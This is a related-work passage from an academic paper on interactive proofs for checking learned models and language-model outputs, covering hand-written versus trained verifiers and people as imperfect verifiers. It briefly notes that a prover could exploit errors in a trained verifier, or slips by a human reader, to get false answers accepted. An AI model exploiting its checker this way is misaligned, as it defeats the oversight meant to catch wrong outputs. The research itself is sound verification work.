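Related work applies interactive proofs to the whole model. According to *Neural Interactive Proofs* (2024), Goldwasser and co-authors introduced protocols in 2020 that prove a learned model is probably approximately correct on a given distribution. The paper notes that these protocols and self-proving models both depend on hand-written verifiers, and it studies trained networks as verifiers instead. Trained verifiers could extend the approach to tasks for which nobody can write a verifier, but they may have errors that a prover could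 exploit to get false answers accepted.

People are also imperfect verifiers. *Human-LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* observes that the classical theory treats the verifier as an algorithm that performs every check exactly, and that most work on verifying model outputs makes a similar assumption. A person reading a long argument from a language model may skip a step or accept a bad one, in which case the soundness guarantee would no longer hold. For a task such as summarising a document, a verifier also has no exact definition of a right answer to apply.
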